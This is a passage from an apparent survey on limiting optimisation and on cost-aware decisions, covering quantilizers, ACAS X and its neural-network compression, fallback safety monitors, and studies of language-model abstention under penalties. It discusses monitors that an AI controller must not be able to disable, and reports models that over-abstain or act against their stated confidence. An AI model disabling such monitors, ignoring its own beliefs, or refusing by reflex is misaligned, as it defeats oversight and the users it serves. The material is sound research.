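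When some estimates are less reliable than others, the correction can also change their order. An estimate of 3 with an error of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with an error of 0.5 shrinks to 1.6, so the agent should choose the second option. This works only if the agent knows roughly how much true values vary and how large its errors are. An agent that thinks its error is 0.5 when it is really 2 will barely correct an estimate that needs a large correction.

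### Quantilizers

Large errors are most dangerous when an agent searches among unusual options, because an estimate that works well for ordinary ones may fail there. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits how hard it searches. It needs a trusted distribution P, which gives a probability to each action, such as how often a competent person would take it. The quantilizer then does the following:

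1. It ranks the actions by estimated value.
2. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together have a probability of q under P.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under P.

If q = 1, the agent imitates P. As q approaches 0, the agent comes closer to always taking the highest-ranked action P allows. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact formula that also covers actions tied at the cut-off.

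Whatever the estimates are, no action's probability rises above P(x)/q. Let c(x) be any cost of action x that can't be negative, and Q(x) the probability that the quantilizer takes x. Then

Σ Q(x) × c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(x) × c(x).

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under P. This holds for costs that nobody has measured or thought of, including irreversible ones.

Suppose an AI system chooses a maintenance schedule for the chemical plant from 10,000 that the plant's engineers would be equally likely to choose. It scores them by estimated savings, and the scores follow a bell curve. One schedule leaves out a vital inspection and would cause an accident with a loss of 5,000. The scores don't account for the accident, so this schedule looks cheapest and ranks first.

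| Method | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of the accident | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose as the engineers would | 0 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1% | 5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 2.67 | 1% | 50 |
| Take the highest score | 3.85 | 100% | 5,000 |

With q = 0.01, the system gets about 70 per cent of the improvement in score with 1 per cent of the risk. Demski and Garrabrant compare the idea to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. The pick is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected every apple.

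They also ask where trusted distributions come from. Records of what people have done are an obvious source, but an action that is harmless when one engineer takes it occasionally could be dangerous if an AI system takes it in every plant at once. The bound is also only relative to the risk of the engineers' own choices. If those choices caused an accident one time in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one as often as one time in 10. And since the quantilizer never takes an action with zero probability under P, it can't find a safer schedule that no engineer would have considered.

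The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent applies the method separately to each step of a plan. With q = 0.1 and five steps, a dangerous sequence can become up to 10⁵ times as likely as under P. If the agent quantilizes over whole plans, the limit is still 10 times, but this requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects that limiting optimisation in this way sacrifices too much performance, because it restricts the agent's planning everywhere. In the example, the system gives up about 30 per cent of the possible improvement on every choice because one schedule in 10,000 is dangerous. That sacrifice is worthwhile if the loss is 5,000 but not if it is small, so the objection is weakest for decisions where errors do the most harm. Choosing q remains a problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017)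 uses quantilization for agents whose reward signal may be faulty, but leaves open how an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

### From hand-written rules to an optimised table

Aircraft collision avoidance is a good test of these ideas because engineers have built the same system as a set of heuristics, an optimised policy and a neural network. Large commercial aircraft worldwide carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how it works. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be. If both the time and the distance are small, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming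 the pilot responds after five seconds, and chooses the direction that gives more separation. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation. Many further rules deal with sensor errors and unusual encounters.

TCAS's rules have prevented many collisions, but they depend on assumptions about how pilots behave. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, as an air traffic controller had instructed, and the aircraft collided. TCAS could have prevented the collision by telling the second crew to climb instead, but its rules did not allow it to reverse its instructions in that situation. Engineers later added a rule that did, but such changes are slow, and one version with only a few of them took nearly six years. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025), James Kuchar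 calls TCAS "extremely successful but also very rigid" and says it tends to give false alarms when aircraft fly close together.

Its intended successor, ACAS X, uses a table of actions that a computer works out in advance. The designers describe encounters with a probabilistic model of up to about 10 million states. They give a near-collision a large penalty and each alert or reversal a small one. The computer starts from the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. For each earlier state, it adds each action's penalty to the probability-weighted average penalty of the states that could follow, and stores the action with the lowest total. In the version Kochenderfer and colleagues describe, this takes about 10 minutes on an ordinary computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system only estimates the current state and looks it up in the table once a second.

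The table includes some tactics that surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be best to wait briefly and see which ends up higher, since an early alert might send them the wrong way.

Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, compared TCAS and ACAS X in millions of simulated encounters. With TCAS, the probability of a near-collision was 3.60 per cent of what it would be with no system, and with ACAS X it was 1.48 per cent. ACAS X also gave 50 or 59 per cent fewer alerts (the study gives both figures), and 28 per cent fewer alerts that required a disruptive climb or descent. The laboratory that ran the comparison was also developing ACAS X, and the simulations relied on models of pilots and aircraft, so these figures don't establish how much safer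 ACAS X would be in service.

The first optimised version was unacceptable. It reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS, and in one simulated encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. The optimiser made these reversals because the cost function penalised them only lightly. The designers raised the penalty for a reversal and made it infinite for any further reversal in the same encounter, which amounts to putting a hand-written rule inside the optimisation. They spent 15 months and nine versions on changes like this, and the final version had about two thirds fewer reversals than TCAS.

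The model could also omit something important. In the 2012 tests, an earlier version gave 38 per cent more alerts than TCAS when aircraft were approaching parallel runways, because the designers had not modelled such approaches. They later made a separate table for these approaches. Optimising in advance let the designers fix faults by changing the model and costs instead of thousands of interacting rules, but they still had to find the faults.

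### Compressing the table into a neural network

ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns. Its full table took up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a reduced table of more than 2 gigabytes was too large for certified aircraft computers. A version under 120 megabytes would have fit on older computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a 2.4-megabyte network to reproduce the table's scores. With ordinary training, the average error in the scores was small, but the top-ranked action often changed. They therefore penalised errors more heavily when these could change the top-ranked action, and the share of turning advice that the network preserved rose from 72–74 per cent to 90–94 per cent.

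One large network took 50 times as long as the table to give an answer. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, each for a different part of the problem, which answered slightly faster than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision rate of 1.45 in 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. They also gave slightly fewer alerts, although reversals rose from 2.7 to 3.1 per cent. An approximation can match an optimal policy here because the table is optimal only for a simplified grid of states. Real encounters fall between the grid points, where the network's scores change smoothly but the table uses the nearest point.

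These averages can hide errors in the states that matter most. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five widely used ACAS Xu networks with the tables state by state. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the tables advised no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where the tables advised a turn. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, such as a sharp left turn instead of a gentle one, and the study didn't include simulations to find out how many would lead to collisions. But simulations of typical encounters can't show that all the disagreements are harmless, because they might not reach the states where the network is wrong.

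Formal verification can check a particular requirement in every state. Reluplex, one such method, turns the network into a system of equations and searches for an input that violates the requirement, such as a nearby intruder that triggers no alert. If it proves that none exists, the network meets the requirement for every input in the stated range. Engineers had used Reluplex to check ten requirements on some of the 45 networks.

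Boniol and colleagues then checked the same requirements on an exact compressed copy of the tables. Four of the ten failed on at least one table, and in each case the original table also violated the requirement. So a network can pass a formal check that the policy it imitates would fail. Either the tables are wrong in those states or the requirements don't describe what a safe system should do, and engineers can't determine which from the proof.

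The exact copy is a binary decision diagram, which consists of a series of yes/no questions about the encounter and stores identical branches only once. The next table compares its size and average speed on a desktop computer with those of the other versions. A "safety net" keeps parts of the original table for states where the network is unreliable.

| Version | Size per table | Average time per decision |
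|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | 123 microseconds |
| Neural networks | 0.5 MB | 1.6 microseconds |
| Networks with a safety net | at least 65 MB | not given |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | 0.45 microseconds |

For encounters with one other aircraft, the diagram saves space without losing accuracy. It does this by removing repetition, since neighbouring states usually have the same best action. But it stores only that action, while the table and the networks give a score for every action. ACAS Xu uses those scores to combine threats from several aircraft, so the diagram can't yet replace the table or the networks in those encounters.

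### Verified fallback controllers

Engineers can also use a complex controller without proving that it is always safe, if a simpler one can take over in time. They prove that the simple controller keeps the system safe when it starts from any state in a known set. A monitor then switches to the simple controller before the complex one can take the system outside that set. The separate safety circuit that Foster recommends for AI agents would also have to act this early, because blocking a dangerous command isn't enough if the system is already in a state from which it can't recover.

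Suppose the chemical plant's vessel can withstand 100 bar, its pressure can rise by at most 2 bar a second, and an emergency valve needs 10 seconds to stop the rise. The monitor checks the pressure once a second. If the pressure is just under 78 bar at one check, it can reach almost 80 by the next and almost 100 by the time the valve stops the rise. The monitor must therefore open the valve whenever the pressure is at least 78 bar. Below that, a neural network or a language model can run the plant in any way, as long as it can't disable the monitor or the valve.

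With this monitor, the plant can't operate between 78 and 100 bar, even when the complex controller could have done so safely. The guarantee also depends on a model, though a much simpler one. If the pressure can rise by 3 bar a second, it can reach 111 bar despite the monitor. To allow for that, the engineers would have to open the valve at 67 bar and lose another 11 bar of operating range.

Collision avoidance is harder because an aircraft has no equivalent of shutting down, so a safety net falls back on the original table's advice instead. Each table has about 90 million states, so engineers can compare the network with the table in every one to find where they need the fallback. The fallback protects against compression errors but preserves the table's own mistakes, including any dangerous ones among the violations that Boniol and colleagues found.

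## Whether language models adjust their choices to the cost of error

The designers of ACAS X could make it reverse its advice less often by raising a penalty in its cost function. People who use a language model usually have no cost function to change, but they can state the penalty in the prompt. To test whether this works, researchers give a model a question, tell it what a correct answer earns and what a wrong one loses, and let it abstain, or decline to answer, for a known penalty. A model that takes the penalty for wrong answers into account should abstain more often as that penalty rises.

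### The answering threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ and abstaining earns 0. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × λ. This is above 0 when p × (1 + λ) is greater than λ, so the model should answer when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

This is the general decision threshold with a penalty of λ for a wrong answer and 1 for needlessly declining to answer. The last column of the table shows the average score of a model that answers every question and gets 90 per cent right.

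| Penalty λ | Answer only if p is above | Score if always answering, 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.909 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 0.990 | −9.1 |

A model that always abstains scores 0, so it beats the 90 per cent model at penalties of 10 and 100. A constant abstention rate can still be correct. If a model has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right on every question, it should answer them all at each of these penalties. The test is therefore informative only on questions the model often gets wrong.

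### Models that keep answering

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, declined to answer more often when the penalty for a wrong answer was higher. In their test, called RiskEval, they varied the penalty from 0 to 100 and asked each model to state its confidence as a number. The questions came from school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that these models mostly get wrong. The models declined barely more often as the penalty rose, even where they should have declined nearly every question. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

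Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found a similar result with 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They tested the models with no penalty for wrong answers and with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained under any condition, although the models were wrong 6 to 36 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 25 or more, every model would have scored better by answering none of the questions.

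A few models did abstain more often on graduate-level science questions when wrong answers were penalised. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9 per cent of them with no penalty and 20.8 per cent with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 1.6 to 10.9 per cent. Both models still abstained far too rarely, because a penalty of 100 means that answering requires 99 per cent certainty, and without a penalty none of the 11 models got more than about 74 per cent of these questions right.

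A model can rightly decide to abstain and then answer anyway, as DeepSeek-V3 did on a question about two people's total salary after a rise, where a wrong answer would lose 5 points. Its written reasoning noted that the wording was ambiguous and concluded that "I don't know" was safest, but it still gave $99,076.92. Mohamadi and colleagues count this as wrong, but it is the correct total if both salaries rose by 40 per cent, which is a natural reading. Doubtful answer keys matter a lot at high penalties. At a penalty of 100, even a model that solves every problem correctly and answers them all will score below 0 if the key is wrong on more than about 1 per cent of questions. The results at penalties of 5 and 10 are therefore sounder evidence.

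### Poor calibration and ignored beliefs

A model may answer too often because it is overconfident, or because it reports a sensible probability and doesn't act on it. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues calculated what each model would have scored if a simple program had answered only when the model's stated confidence exceeded λ / (1 + λ). The table shows results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are divided by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable, and always abstaining still scores 0.

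| Model | Average stated confidence | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Choices that fit the stated confidence | Model's own score | Score with the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 50 points | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 73 points | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 58 points | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 48 points | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |

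GPT-5-nano lost most of its points by ignoring its own confidence, which was usually low enough that the program would have abstained. A model that acts on its confidence can also decide very badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted in line with its confidence more often than the other nine models, but its confidence was so inflated that it had one of the worst scores with the program.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to models not acting on what they know. On this exam, the models' stated confidence was clearly also at fault, since all ten scored below 0 even with the program. The graduate-level science questions give a clearer example of the failure to act. GPT-5-nano's confidence on those questions was off by only 9 points on average, yet the program would have raised its score across all penalties from 0.16 to 0.26. Even this evidence assumes that the stated confidence is the model's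 real belief, and Wang and colleagues accept that the probability driving the answer inside the network might be different.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested more directly whether models can act on a probability by supplying one to 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns t, so a model should answer when p, its probability of being correct, is above t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 are equivalent to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer when a correct one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0.

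The prompt gave the model its own earlier answer, a stated chance that the answer was correct (70 per cent, for example) and a choice between giving the answer and abstaining. At 70 per cent, the model should give the answer if the threshold t is 0.5 and abstain if t is 0.9. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following the rule, the average score was 0.04. It rose to 0.18 when the prompt gave the same numbers but included no question. Some models relied partly on their own estimates rather than the stated chance, so ignoring the threshold may not fully explain the low score.

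Larger models did better on this exercise, but size helped little with real decisions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 when Moon supplied the probability. When the model had to judge its own answers and the prompt explicitly offered abstention, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

### The wording that offers abstention

Moon also found that the way a prompt offers abstention can matter far more than the threshold. One version of the prompt stated only the scoring rule, while another also told the model to reply with just its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows how often, on average, the 12 small models abstained on 500 factual questions.

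| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect on abstention when the line was included, and made the models abstain slightly less when it was left out. Without the line, the models sometimes declined a question at a lower threshold and answered it at a higher one. These reversals affected up to 40 per cent of a model's questions, and no fixed belief about the answer could justify them. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the same rule produced abstention rates of 35 and 10 per cent.

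With the second prompt, the models abstained on 91 per cent of questions at 0.75 and just as often at 0.5. The extra line had made them abstain too often when the penalty was small. Moon estimates that with a well-calibrated threshold at 0.5, they would have answered 46 per cent of the questions and got 71 per cent of those right. Someone who tested only at 0.75 would have missed this and might have concluded that the models were careful about errors.

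Larger models may be less rigid. Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the threshold in the prompt, and Moon reports that they found four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

### Utilities inferred from choices

Researchers can also infer the utilities that would explain a model's choices. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming contracts. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code worked and lost $1 if it didn't, so a model that weighed gains and losses equally should have accepted whenever its chance of success was above 50 per cent. The researchers chose contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing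 on average, while accepting only those the model could complete would earn $0.50 per contract offered. The model estimated its chance of success before each decision and could see the results of its earlier contracts.

All the models overestimated their chances of success. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its decisions as it failed, and made about zero profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and became more profitable. Its acceptance rate fell much more than its estimates did, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion.

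Suppose a model accepts only when it puts its chance of success above 70 per cent. If it maximises expected utility, 0.7 times the value of gaining $1 must equal 0.3 times the harm of losing $1 at that threshold, so losing a dollar must count about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. Barkan and colleagues fitted utilities to each model's decisions and found that all the models were roughly rational given their inflated estimates of success.

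The same choices could also arise if, after several failures, a model treated its stated 70 per cent as 50 and valued gains and losses equally. It would then be correcting for overconfidence rather than showing risk aversion. Offering the model bets with known odds could separate the two explanations, because a risk-averse model would still turn down a 60 per cent chance of winning a dollar against a 40 per cent chance of losing one.

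Barkan and colleagues' conclusion that models act on their beliefs can be reconciled with RiskEval's results because the two tests used different penalties. In Barkan and colleagues' test, a model gained $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure, so it should accept a contract when it thinks its chance of success is above 0.5. An overconfident model nearly always reports a higher chance than that, so accepting almost every contract fits its beliefs. In RiskEval, too, choices mostly fitted the models' stated confidence at penalties up to 5, but the mismatch became severe from 10 upwards. Barkan and colleagues did not test whether a model would become more selective if it lost $10 for a failure.

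### Training with penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues think models keep answering because of how developers train them. A common method gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. They changed the reward to 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, and trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, for each value of λ. The first three result columns below show how four of the copies did on competition mathematics problems not used in training. The last three give each copy's score at different penalties, calculated from the first three.

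| Penalty in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 0.77 | −0.26 | −10.6 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 0.81 | 0.25 | −5.4 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 0.77 | 0.30 | −4.4 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 0.60 | 0.35 | −2.1 |

Training with a penalty clearly helps at that penalty and at others near it, but it doesn't prepare a model for much larger ones. At a penalty of 100, even the most cautious copy would do worse than always abstaining, because it is right on about 96 per cent of the problems it answers and would need to be right on 99 per cent. The figures may also slightly overstate performance, because Mohamadi and colleagues used the same problems to choose which stage of training to report.

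Training directly with a very large penalty for wrong answers can fail. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain on everything, which scores 0. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 would have scored 0.56 under the penalty of 20, so training at 20 failed to find a better policy that was available.

A user would probably prefer one model that adjusts to whatever penalty the prompt states. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying the penalty and stating it each time. The model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 for separate copies trained with one penalty each. A copy trained with only the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better overall than this model. When copies were trained on one set of medical questions, their caution did carry over to another set, where they made a similar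 trade-off between errors and abstentions.

The separate copies can work in a chain, where the most cautious one answers first and passes any problem it declines to the next. On the mathematics problems, a chain of five copies got 90 per cent right with fewer than two queries per problem on average. But the last copies in the chain tend to guess, and the chain got the other 10 per cent wrong. At a penalty of 10 it would score about −0.10, while the most cautious copy alone scores 0.35. When the penalty for errors is high, the problems that the cautious copy declines should go to something more reliable, such as a person.

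Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model differently, on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at an untrained threshold of 0.3, where it should have answered more. A second version, trained at four thresholds, correctly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions much less cautious. At a threshold of 0.75, the share of questions they answered rose to about 93 per cent, from 1 per cent for the first version and 5 per cent for the second.

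### Training for coherent decisions

Yamin and colleagues tried to train models, without using rewards, to act in line with their beliefs. When a prompt stated costs as well as evidence, each of their six small models was trained to keep the probability it had given from the evidence alone and to choose the action that the decision threshold prescribes for that probability. Some versions gave only a short answer, and others wrote out the calculation.

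For three of the larger models, the versions that wrote out the calculation contradicted their own probabilities in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions when the prompt presented the costs in a familiar way. The short-answer versions also changed their estimates much less than before when costs were introduced. The error rate of their decisions was at most 3 percentage points higher in new subject areas than in familiar ones.

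The trained models did much worse when the costs came in an unfamiliar form, such as a choice between a certain payment and an uncertain one after training on bets and insurance. When training left out a whole class of presentations, the short-answer versions contradicted their own probabilities in 16 to 43 per cent of decisions. Three of the versions that wrote out the calculation did worse than the untrained models did with a step-by-step prompt. The models had apparently learned to interpret particular kinds of problem more than to compare expected costs in general.

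Training also taught the models to detect when the prompt left out a cost. Five of the six then correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing at least 93 per cent of the time. But this training made them worse at decisions where nothing was missing, so Yamin and colleagues used one trained model to check for missing costs and another to make decisions when the prompt was complete. For five of the six base models, this pair handled 88 to 99 per cent of cases correctly.

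None of these studies tested extreme penalties, since the penalty for one error was never more than ten times the penalty for the other. Yamin and colleagues held some subjects and presentations out of training, but no penalty ratios. The training also does not improve poor calibration.

### Thresholds set outside the model

A program outside the model can also make the decision, as in Wang and colleagues' calculation. The model supplies an answer and a confidence score, and the program releases the answer only if the score is above the threshold. Raising the penalty then makes the system at least as cautious as before, however the prompt is worded. How well this works depends on how accurate the scores are, and developers usually have to correct them using questions with known answers.

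Moon corrected the small models' scores in this way. At a threshold of 0.5, the program scored 0.092 more than always abstaining, compared with 0.025 for the prompt that explicitly offered abstention. At 0.75 and 0.9, neither method scored much more than always abstaining. The correction also depended on the questions it was fitted to. When Moon fitted it to the factual questions in TriviaQA and applied it to those in PopQA, the program answered 29 per cent of the PopQA questions at a threshold of 0.75 and did worse than always abstaining. When the correction was fitted to PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious, which is a safer mistake.

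Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate checker to judge whether Qwen3-14B's answers were correct. They tested it at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which correspond to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7. On TriviaQA, the checker released answers to 30.9 per cent of questions, and 14.5 per cent of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's corrected confidence released answers to only 20.2 per cent of questions, and a larger share of those, 23.0 per cent, were wrong. On a different set of questions, the checker still beat the filter but did worse than always abstaining, the same weakness that Moon found.

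Terven and colleagues also trained the answering model itself with penalties and found no consistent improvement. But Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each penalty, and these copies outperformed a model that was trained to state its confidence and then used with a threshold. Differences in training and task may explain the conflicting results. Mohamadi and colleagues used nearly 4,000 mathematics problems, where longer reasoning can reveal whether a solution works. Terven and colleagues trained for several penalties at once on 504 factual questions, where a model can't work out an answer it doesn't know. A specialised copy may be worth training when the penalty is stable and the task is checkable, while an external threshold is easier to change when the penalty varies.

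In some decisions, a system cannot abstain. A moderation system, for example, has to either allow or block each message. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, make blocking the default and limit the share of allowed messages that turn out to be harmful. If the limit is 5 per cent, one simple method is to allow any message to which the model gives less than a 5 per cent chance of being harmful. Another is to pick a cut-off that met the limit on past cases. Across six data sets, simple methods like these exceeded the limit in about half of the settings where the researchers could measure the result. The first method is risky because a model's probabilities can be inaccurate. Those of the commercial model Jev were off by about 3 percentage points on one moderation data set and 29 on a task of filtering scientific documents.

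A stricter method, called Learn Then Test, accepts a cut-off only when the results on past cases would be unlikely if the true error rate were above the limit. Its error rate exceeded the limit in 7.8 per cent of settings. However, strict limits need a lot of data. At the level of proof Messoudi and Mansar require, a limit of 5 per cent needs at least 45 allowed cases, none of them harmful, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 would need about 2,300. They tested limits between 5 and 50 per cent, which are far too loose when an error could be disastrous. The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and results from Moon and from Terven and colleagues suggest that a change of questions can easily break this assumption.

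### Scoring models when errors differ in cost

Ordinary accuracy scores hide all of these problems because they count every error equally. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of 15,000 questions, each with its own cost of error, L. Half of the questions have no answer, for example because they leave out necessary information, so the right response is to refuse. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1, a wrong answer loses L, and a needless refusal loses C, which Lei and colleagues set at 2 because the user then has to seek help elsewhere.

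If a question has an answer, the model should give its own when p − (1 − p) × L is at least −C, which means when

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

With L = 10 and C = 2, the threshold is 0.73, compared with 0.91 when refusing carries no penalty. A model that refuses everything now also incurs losses, which is more realistic for a system that people depend on.

Lei and colleagues set the costs by asking language models to compare four questions at a time and pick those where a failure would do the most and the least harm. They turned these comparisons into a numerical scale and checked some of the results against human judgements. To calculate the final score, UtilityAUC, they rank a model's responses by how strongly the model favours giving them, keep a growing share from the top, count the rest as abstentions, and average the total utility over all shares. The score ranges from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).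 In the main comparison, the ranking only separated answers from refusals.

| Model | UtilityAUC | Correct on questions with an answer | Refused when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.823 | 62% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.779 | 70% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 0.735 | 61% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.730 | 75% | 62% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, answered far more questions correctly than the older GPT-5 but scored slightly lower because it also answered more questions that it should have refused. In Google's Flash series the score rose a little with each version, so newer models don't always score lower. The table shows results with reasoning switched off. Lei and colleagues also tested four models with reasoning switched on, and all four became more accurate and refused less often. The overall score rose from 0.70 to 0.73 for GPT-5.6 Luna and fell from 0.75 to 0.69 for MiMo V2.5.

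UtilityBench has some weaknesses as a measure of costly errors. Every wrong answer to the same question loses the same amount, so a medicine dose 1 per cent too high counts as much as one ten times too high. Half of the questions also test whether a model notices a flaw in the question, which is a different skill from knowing when it is unsure of an answer.

UtilityBench shows that some 2026 models still answer when they should refuse, but each question has a single cost, so the results don't show whether a model would change its choice if that cost rose. The tests that do raise the penalty mostly used older or smaller models. The newest large commercial model in RiskEval was Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, and Mohamadi and colleagues used even older models. It is therefore unclear whether the 2026 models have become more responsive to a stated penalty. A test of this would give them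 the same hard questions at several penalties and word the offer to abstain the same way each time.

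## Shortcuts in clinical and crisis decisions made by language models

A stated penalty gives a model a reason to change its answer. Researchers can also look for shortcuts by changing something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, and checking whether the answer changes. Most of these experiments use small gambles or routine office tasks. Errors in medicine or war would be far more serious, but the right decision in those fields is often harder to determine.

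### Order, framing and past results in risky choices

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 language models and 360 people to choose between gambles. They compared the choices with those of an agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. They used three pairs of gambles:

| Option A | Option B | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
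| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair of options also appeared as losses, which makes the other option better. The researchers swapped their order and varied whether the model had to explain its choice. In some versions, they replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs.

The models fell into two groups. Large commercial models built for reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly always chose the option with the higher expected payoff. Across all the conditions, the correlation between their choices and the ideal agent's was between 0.86 and 1. For the second group, conversational models such as GPT-4.1, it was below 0.5. For people it was 0.14, probably because the researchers chose gambles on which people tend to depart from expected payoff.

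Order effects are the clearest errors here, since no attitude to risk can justify choosing an option because it is listed first. Swapping the order of the options hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones.

The results on gains and losses are harder to interpret. The conversational models scored worse than people, but that doesn't show that they were less rational. Ge and colleagues count an agent as fully consistent if it switches options when gains become losses. Someone who takes a certain gain of 3,500 but gambles to avoid a certain loss of 3,500 therefore gets a perfect score, although this is a well-known human departure from maximizing expected payoff. A cautious agent that takes the certain option both times gets the lowest score, even though its choices can fit expected utility theory.

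All the commercial models moved away from the ideal agent's choices when past payoffs replaced the stated odds. The shift was large for the conversational models and usually small for the reasoning models. Some of it may be reasonable, because with 20 past payoffs for each option in the first pair, the worse option has the higher average nearly half the time.

Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain much of the difference between the groups. A small Qwen model trained for mathematics chose much more like the ideal agent than the ordinary version of the same size. But smaller open reasoning models lost much of their advantage when given past payoffs instead of odds. Asking a conversational model for a mathematical explanation did not replace this training, and often worked less well than asking for a single sentence.

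### Settling on one option too early

An agent that doesn't know the odds has to learn them by trying the options. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a model to assign each of 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to one of two helpers. Helper A was right 60 per cent of the time and helper B 50 per cent. The model could see each helper's record so far, and its prompt included a reminder that a helper with few attempts might deserve another try.

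Always choosing the helper with the better record can go wrong almost immediately. If the model tries each helper once, there is a 20 per cent chance that A fails and B succeeds. A's record then stays at 0 per cent because the model never uses A again. Using B for all 50 questions gives about five fewer correct answers than using A.

Choi and colleagues compared the models with a standard rule, the upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus for options with few trials. It picks the helper with the highest value of

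success rate + √(ln t / n),

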